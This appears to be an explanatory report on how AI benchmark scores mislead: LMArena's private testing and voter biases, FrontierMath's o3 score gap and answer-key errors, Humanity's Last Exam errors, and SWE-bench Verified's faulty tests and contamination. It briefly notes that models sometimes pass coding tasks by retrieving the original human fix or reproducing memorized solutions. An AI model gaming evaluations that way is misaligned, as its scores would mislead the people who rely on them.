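LMArena said the study had put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The study's low figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding its figure for open-weight models brings the total to almost 39%. LMArena agreed that it shows the highest-rated models more often, and said this gives visitors a better experience.

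Old prompts are useful for training because people repeat themselves. Cohere's models received 7.3% of their December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from LMArena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

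| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the study its headline figure of a 112% gain. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how people would vote on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with LMArena's. But that correlation was measured on other models, and it might not hold for a model trained to do well on these particular prompts. The experiment is good evidence that LMArena data helps with LMArena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many rating points a developer would gain. The MMLU scores show no sign of a broader improvement.

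### What a vote measures

An LMArena rating measures how often the site's visitors prefer a model's answers. Whether it also measures quality depends on who votes, what they ask and what sways them.

The prompts are unrepresentative of what people use AI for. One published sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. Singh and colleagues note that the site's users lean towards software developers and that it limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out work on long documents.

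Voters may also reward answers that look good. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If Surge picked a winner every time, random choices would have disagreed with the voters about as often. In one example, someone asks Maverick's LMArena version what time it is and gets bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer. But Surge has a commercial reason to criticize a free alternative to its reviewers, and disagreeing with a vote doesn't prove the voter wrong, especially on a matter of taste.

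Arena's own data is better evidence that votes depend on more than content. When Arena began inserting matchups into ordinary chats in 2026, it found two biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. People favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with.

Arena corrects for such effects by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes between them. The plain formula would give it a lead of about 70 points. If the formula includes a term for length, and voters favor long answers to the same degree in other matchups, it attributes the 70 points to length and rates the models as equal.

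The correction can also go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including a step the user needed. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently for answers based on web searches than for ordinary chat. It went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions in private and withdraw any of them. Arena shares the ratings and conversations with the developer. If the developer then releases the model, Arena marks its rating "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in, though the policy doesn't specify a number. Arena introduced this label in September 2025. It had earlier planned to mark ratings only when a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once.

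Other rules would have caught Maverick. A developer that wants a launch-day rating for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The April 2026 version of the policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The current version no longer mentions this.

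Arena now has more money at stake in its relations with AI companies. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and to publish every rating permanently. Arena has done neither. It now requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating, though it says it typically collects more. At that minimum, a developer that tested 27 equally good versions could still expect the highest-scoring one to launch with a rating about 22 points too high.

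## FrontierMath: the o3 score, access to the problems and errors in the answer key

Later in April 2025, OpenAI faced a complaint much like the one about Llama 4. Its newly released reasoning model, o3, scored about 10% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, though OpenAI had reported about 25% the previous December. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers. In 2026, FrontierMath's makers had to correct or remove about two in five of the problems.

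### Hard problems with short answers

Epoch AI, which also tests models on other people's benchmarks, built FrontierMath from several hundred original problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

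Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can mark it. The model may run Python code while it works, and it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. The program checks only the answer, so a model that guesses correctly from a numerical pattern scores as well as one that could prove the result. This makes the score an incomplete measure of skill at mathematical research, which mostly consists of finding proofs.

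Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems to limit contamination. It ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. However, OpenAI has access to much of the benchmark.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it, and said it could solve about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI published its own result for the released model on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The two scores are 15 points apart. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for the difference.

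OpenAI qualified the 25% score at launch. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said on the livestream that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to *Nobody's Perfect*. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for example by thinking for longer or making several attempts. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's 10%. A comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, apparently from someone at Epoch AI, says OpenAI's announcement of the smaller o3-mini also gave two scores, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%.

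Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says only that the gap "might be due to" a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. *Nobody's Perfect* presents the possibility of more test-time compute as a conclusion that Epoch AI had reached.

Extra compute is still the best-documented explanation for the gap, because Chen mentioned it at the time and OpenAI published a low score next to the high one. Epoch AI's token limit may have widened the gap. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. That suggests o3 had only about 100,000.

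There is also good evidence that the model had changed. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI said the released o3 was "tuned for speed". The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, also said the public o3 was a different model. But nobody has published scores for both versions under the same FrontierMath setup, so the size of the effect is unknown.

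The different set of problems can't explain the whole gap if the newer set kept nearly all the older problems. A model that solved 45 of the original 180 (25%) and none of the additions would still score 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. OpenAI hasn't described the harness it used.

The 25% FrontierMath score was probably a real result from an expensive setup and an unreleased version of o3. A customer who bought o3 in April should have expected a score closer to 10%.

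### Who paid for the problems and who could see them

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Under their agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as the funder but still didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 250 of them and would receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

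Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this arrangement. Epoch AI acknowledged that contributors had raised concerns and said its communication with them "should have been more systematic and transparent". The agreement didn't prohibit Epoch AI from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch AI promised to contact them individually and to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

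The 10% score is evidence that o3 hadn't memorized the answers in training, because a model that had memorized 250 answers would have done much better, even with little time to think. Access to the problems could still have given OpenAI an advantage over rivals without it, because a developer that knows what the problems look like can write similar ones for training, or choose the version of a model and harness that does best on them.

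The 50 held-out problems let Epoch AI check for an unfair advantage. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, that would suggest the solutions had helped. With only 50 held-out problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points for a model that solves about 25% of each group, so a single run would probably miss a smaller boost. OpenAI also has the statements of the held-out problems, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them or train its models on similar problems.

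The secrecy had another cost, because outside mathematicians couldn't check the answers.

### Errors in two problems out of five

Epoch AI announced on May 11, 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released a corrected version on June 12, after people had reviewed the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 123 problems were corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and that 12 were corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, and 338 remain. The share is higher than the third flagged in May, perhaps because it includes problems with less serious faults.

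Earlier, in January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader was mishandling one Tier 4 problem and that the statement of another was wrong. It also corrected a mistake in one of the public problems. Several models had correctly answered that problem as written, but their answers didn't match the key.

The errors also cast doubt on the estimate in Epoch AI's October 2025 article "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". Models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The review later left 58% of the problems unchanged. The solved problems and the unchanged ones needn't be the same, since a problem can have a small fault and still have the right answer in the key. But some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably unsolved because of errors in the test.

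Correcting the problems had a large effect on scores. Epoch AI reported that the Tier 4 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 35% to 73%, while the ranking of models stayed similar. At first sight, that is too large a rise for 19 corrected or removed problems out of 50. Epoch AI scores models only on the private problems, of which there were 48 in the old Tier 4 and 41 in the new one, so the percentages correspond to 17 and 30 correct answers. The most that the changes alone could have done is this:

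| | Correct | Problems scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 17 | 48 | 35% |
| After removing seven problems that GPT-5.5 had failed | 17 | 41 | 41% |
| After it also solves all 12 corrected problems | 29 | 41 | 71% |
| Reported for the new version | 30 | 41 | 73% |

The changes can explain almost all of the rise, but only if GPT-5.5 had failed nearly every faulty problem and then solved nearly every corrected one. At least one of the additional correct answers must have come from a problem that didn't change, which isn't surprising because models often solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next.

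If GPT-5.5 did solve nearly all the corrected problems, it did much better on them than on the unchanged ones, where it solved about 18 of 29. The review method may explain this. An AI system is most likely to expose a wrong answer when it can solve the problem itself, so the review would have found errors mainly in problems that current models could solve. It would have been more likely to miss errors in the hardest problems.

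Weaker models gained less, because a corrected answer key helps only a model that can solve the problem. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (six correct answers) on the old Tier 4 in October 2025 and 19.5% (eight correct answers) on the new one.

### How wrong answers cap a score

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items have wrong answers in the key, and a model never matches a wrong answer. If it solves a share a of the sound items, its score is

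a × (1 − e).

For a perfect solver, a is 1, so the highest possible score is 1 − e. The table shows this limit for several error rates, including the 42% from FrontierMath and two estimates for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

| Share of wrong answers in the key | Perfect solver | Model that solves 90% | Model that solves 80% | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
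| 15.4% | 84.6% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 8.5 points |
| 29% | 71% | 63.9% | 56.8% | 7.1 points |
| 42% | 58% | 52.2% | 46.4% | 5.8 points |

Errors that are spread evenly lower every score by the same proportion, so rankings can stay the same even when many answers are wrong. But the gaps between models shrink, so it takes more items to distinguish two models. Errors concentrated in one subject can also change the ranking, because they most reduce the scores of the models that are best at that subject.

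A score above the cap is a possible sign of contamination, since the model may have seen the answer key. The model may also have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts for the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Unlike FrontierMath's problems, the questions are public, so outsiders can check them.

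In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and a group of experts. Published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers, according to the report quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The evidence supported about half of the answers, and about 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*).

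One question is about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that surveys of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

FutureHouse blamed the way the makers chose questions. The makers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it, and offered prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions. Reviewers didn't have to fully check the reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

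A filter like this concentrates errors, because models will nearly always fail a question if its answer key is wrong. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. If only 5% of the 70,000 had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The 5% is invented, and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but the example shows how careful contributors could still produce an unreliable test.

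The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) replied to FutureHouse in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They had hired students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which they said was close to FutureHouse's method. Reviewers sometimes missed a decades-old paper that settled the matter, and some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience.

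These objections to the 29% are reasonable, since a missing source doesn't make an answer wrong. But the benchmark is still not an exact measure. By its makers' own count, experts dispute nearly one in five answers in these subjects, and the 15.4%, which comes from a sample of 200, has a margin of error of about five points.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and AI models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the revised benchmark, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up between 18% and 33% of the test. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used AI answers in the check,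 so the revised key may favour answers that models already give.

If all 1,143 revisions had corrected wrong answers, and every uncertain question were sound, a perfect solver would have scored 54% on the original test. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65% with tools, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name. Many of the revisions must therefore have left the answer unchanged, unless Claude Fable 5.1 found leaked answers.

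How close Fable 5.1 is to the highest achievable score depends on which estimate of the error rate is right. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, it has about 77% of the available marks. If FutureHouse's 29% held for every subject, it would have about 92%, leaving little room for a better model to improve.

In September 2026, the makers released HLE-Rolling, a corrected version of the benchmark. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Corrections raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a change in a model's score between the two versions doesn't measure either effect separately.

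### GPT-6 Astra's 98%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". OpenAI's table gives 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 scored problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists the same score for Epoch AI's best run of the model, at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, which probably raises the result by no more than one or two problems.

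OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but a model doesn't need that access to do well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% in Epoch AI's tests. The score is also good evidence that few wrong answers remain in Tier 4's answer key, because a model without access to the key would rarely give the same wrong answer.

The corrected test can no longer rank the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem in September 2026, so no later model can score higher. With one run per model, a model must miss at least six of the 41 problems for a sign test to distinguish it from a perfect scorer at the usual 5% threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 missed five, scoring 87.8%, so its gap to GPT-6.1 Sol could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about ten points over Claude Fable 5.1 could also be due to chance.

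Score differences further down the ranking are still informative. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 78.0%, is statistically significant regardless of which problems each model missed. Other recent models range from 56.1% for GPT-6 Luna to 4.9% for Inkling, so the test can measure how far a cheaper or open-weight model is behind the leaders.

However, readers have to check which version a score comes from. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh with 39.6%, below Qwen 3.8 Max's 46.3%. The 39.6% is 19 out of 48, so it almost certainly comes from the old test with the faulty problems, while the Qwen score comes from the new one.

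Epoch AI has since moved to problems without an answer key. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model can't get credit for a lucky guess, but a mistake in translating a question into Lean would still make the result misleading. AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations, and Epoch AI warns that some may contain errors.

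## SWE-bench Verified: harnesses, faulty tests and leaked answers

Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, but the tests can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, came out in August 2024 and became a standard part of launch evaluations. OpenAI, which helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

### One bug and its hidden tests

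OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug in SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, as an example. A user reported that SymPy's kernS function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report included the error message, which shows that the code tried to use a variable named "kern" before giving it a value.

The model gets this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out why "kern" has no value in this case and write a patch, which is a list of lines to add, change or delete. One sensible patch would skip the faulty step whenever "kern" has no value.

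A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group comes from the SymPy developers' own fix. It fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Here, it checks that kernS turns the text into the formula 2x/(x − 1). The second group passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the item only if every test passes.

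### How OpenAI chose the 500 problems

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 popular Python projects. Many of the problems were unfair. In one, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings, but the hidden test requires the function to show a warning worded exactly as the project's developers had agreed in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI dropped a problem if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, mostly because the tests might reject valid solutions or the description was too vague. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty,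 so the increase was not only due to easier problems.

The review made the benchmark fairer but also favored small, clearly described fixes. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three problems to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the problems come from the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small bugs in well-known Python code, but weak evidence that it can design new software.

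### How the harness changes the score

The harness matters much more here than on a multiple-choice test, because it determines how the model reads and edits the code. Brand and Denain got 33% for a version of DeepSeek R1, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Some models often failed to call the tools in Brand and Denain's harness, much as gpt-oss did on the official leaderboard. In later tests by Epoch AI, switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

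Epoch AI rebuilt its harness in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, every model now gets editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles and a very high token limit. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI retested the most important models and removed older results from its default chart. Even two Epoch AI scores may not be comparable if one predates the change.

Testers can avoid such differences by running every model in the same harness. The SWE-bench team does this on one of its leaderboards, which it updated with current models in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). But a shared harness can understate what a model does in the product its developer built for it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives an example from a harder benchmark of the same type. The center reproduced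 OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 with the company's Codex agent, but got lower scores with a harness that offered only a command line.

### Memory limits and luck

The computer a model works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. Anthropic used the same harness throughout but tried six limits on memory and processing power. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest one, which stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

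Increasing resources to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. When resources were increased further, the score rose by almost four points, while technical failures fell by only 1.6 points.

The model was now solving tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages and run out of memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The two versions measure partly different skills, because a tight limit favors economical programming and a loose one favors making good use of resources.

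Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Time limits can also affect scores, and Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but it gives no figures for either. It advises readers to be skeptical of leads under three points unless the setups match.

SWE-bench Verified scores vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the benchmark's problems from three models in two harnesses. A model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation.

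### The 23 problems missing from GPT-5's score

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists 23 problems that it had left out because they didn't run reliably on its computers. The score therefore covers 477 problems. If the other 23 count as failures, it becomes

0.749 × 477 / 500 ≈ 71.5%.

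If GPT-5 had solved all 23 missing problems, it would have scored about 76.1%. Another model that solved 73% of the full set would rank below GPT-5 on the published scores, but above it if the missing problems counted as failures.

Counting them all as failures is too harsh, though. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons, but at least one run on the official leaderboard solved 11 of those. Leaving out the 16 would only change GPT-5 mini's leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. GPT-5's score on all 500 problems would probably also have been close to 75%.

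The omission also doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI used the same 477 problems for all its runs, according to *Introducing GPT-5*. Anthropic left out 11 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but later fixed the technical faults and used all 500.

### OpenAI's audit

Progress on the benchmark had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible, so it audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they found.

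The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so an otherwise correct patch fails if it names the function something else. In another, the developers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the model gets a description of only one.

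The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair problems are more common among those. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. As with the wrong answers in FrontierMath, models near that limit would seem to have stopped improving.

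Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. They examined 40 problems that the leaderboard's top five systems had all failed, and judged 14 of them invalid. OpenAI had more reviewers examine more problems, so its count is probably more accurate, but whether a test is unfair is partly a matter of judgment.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, since the problems and solutions are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django may have added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

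OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try different approaches, and another model judged how much each reply revealed. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their solutions.

Some of the examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing, and it correctly proposed returning early, which a good programmer might have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file it came from. That is harder to explain without contamination. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix for another problem when given only its ID.

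OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". This claim is stronger than OpenAI's evidence, which shows that all three models had seen some of the problems but not how many points each gained as a result. Models also sometimes pass by finding the human fix online or in the project's later history, so Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes that history.

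The SWE-bench team still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified. According to the SWE-bench website, the team also released another test in May 2026, ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark, reports that human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public problems (34.1%) to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

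The best score on the public set had already reached 80.3%, but if 30% of the problems are broken and models fail all of them, the highest possible score is 70%. Lenient tests explain part of the difference, because they pass incomplete solutions. The human reviewers gave this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. About 25% had other faults, which would still cap the score at about 75% if no model could pass those problems. Models must therefore have passed some of them by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering the original fix.

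Scale AI released a checked version of its SWE-Bench Pro benchmark with 642 public problems in September 2026, according to the software company Morph. Scale AI also keeps a private set of problems from commercial software. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score on both of Scale AI's leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one. Contamination or harder problems in the private set could explain the gap.

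### Would the project accept the patch?

A project's maintainers may not want a patch even if it passes every test, because they also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will cause trouble later. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers about such patches and reported the results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.

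METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed patches for 95 of the 500 problems from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had previously been merged. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

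On average, the models' pass rates on the automated tests were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR concludes that they would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Many of the rejections were for poor style, but the maintainers also found patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug. GPT-5's patches had more style problems than those from Anthropic's models. There is weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but that result depends on which models are compared.

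The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR's study and OpenAI's audit counted different things, which may partly explain why they seem to disagree about how often tests reject good patches. OpenAI counted tests that could reject some correct solution. METR's maintainers also reviewed particular patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, a small sample, and found a good one for only one problem. The two counts can differ because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad.

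Overly strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while missing standards make its patches look more usable than they are. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because the size of each depends on the model and the project.

### Bug fixes and paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, which are much closer to whole jobs. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, whereas GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified two months earlier.

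Both numbers can be right, because the tasks are very different. Most SWE-bench problems need a change of only a few lines, and they come with a clear description and a program to check the result. A freelance project requires a finished product that would satisfy a client, and one serious flaw can make it unacceptable. The index also covers work other than programming, so a model could be excellent at fixing bugs and still fail most of the projects.

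By November 2026, the best score on the index had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 at high reasoning effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's makers reported the 2.5% and Anthropic the 41.3%, so the setups may differ, but that is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold increase. Over a similar period, scores on SWE-bench Verified had little room left to rise.

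### Three launches in September 2026

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that in early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra. Neither Meta's nor OpenAI's launch table includes SWE-bench Verified. Both tables include DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, and a version of Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's also includes FrontierCode and Artificial Analysis' composite index for coding agents, while Meta's includes SWE Atlas, which tests how well a model understands existing code.

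The table combines results from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. All the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark and publisher | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1, Meta | 75.4 | – | – | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, OpenAI | – | 74.1 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Meta | 88.8 | – | – | 88.8 | 86.7 |
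| Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI | – | 57.9 | 55.8 | 37.3 | 52.6 |

On DeepSWE, the two companies' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agree to within 0.3 points. This agreement is reassuring, although both companies may have relied on the same outside results. Muse Spark 1.3 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points, which is too little to show that it is better, given how much coding scores vary between runs.

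The Terminal-Bench rows can't be combined, because the companies used different versions and the ranking depends on the version. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on version 2.1, two points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but 37.3% on version 4.0, 15 points behind it.

Customers also couldn't use the setting that produced Meta's best scores for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta was holding back "max" reasoning effort for more safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. OpenAI's scores are the best at any effort level, so they don't show what a customer would get at one fixed setting either.

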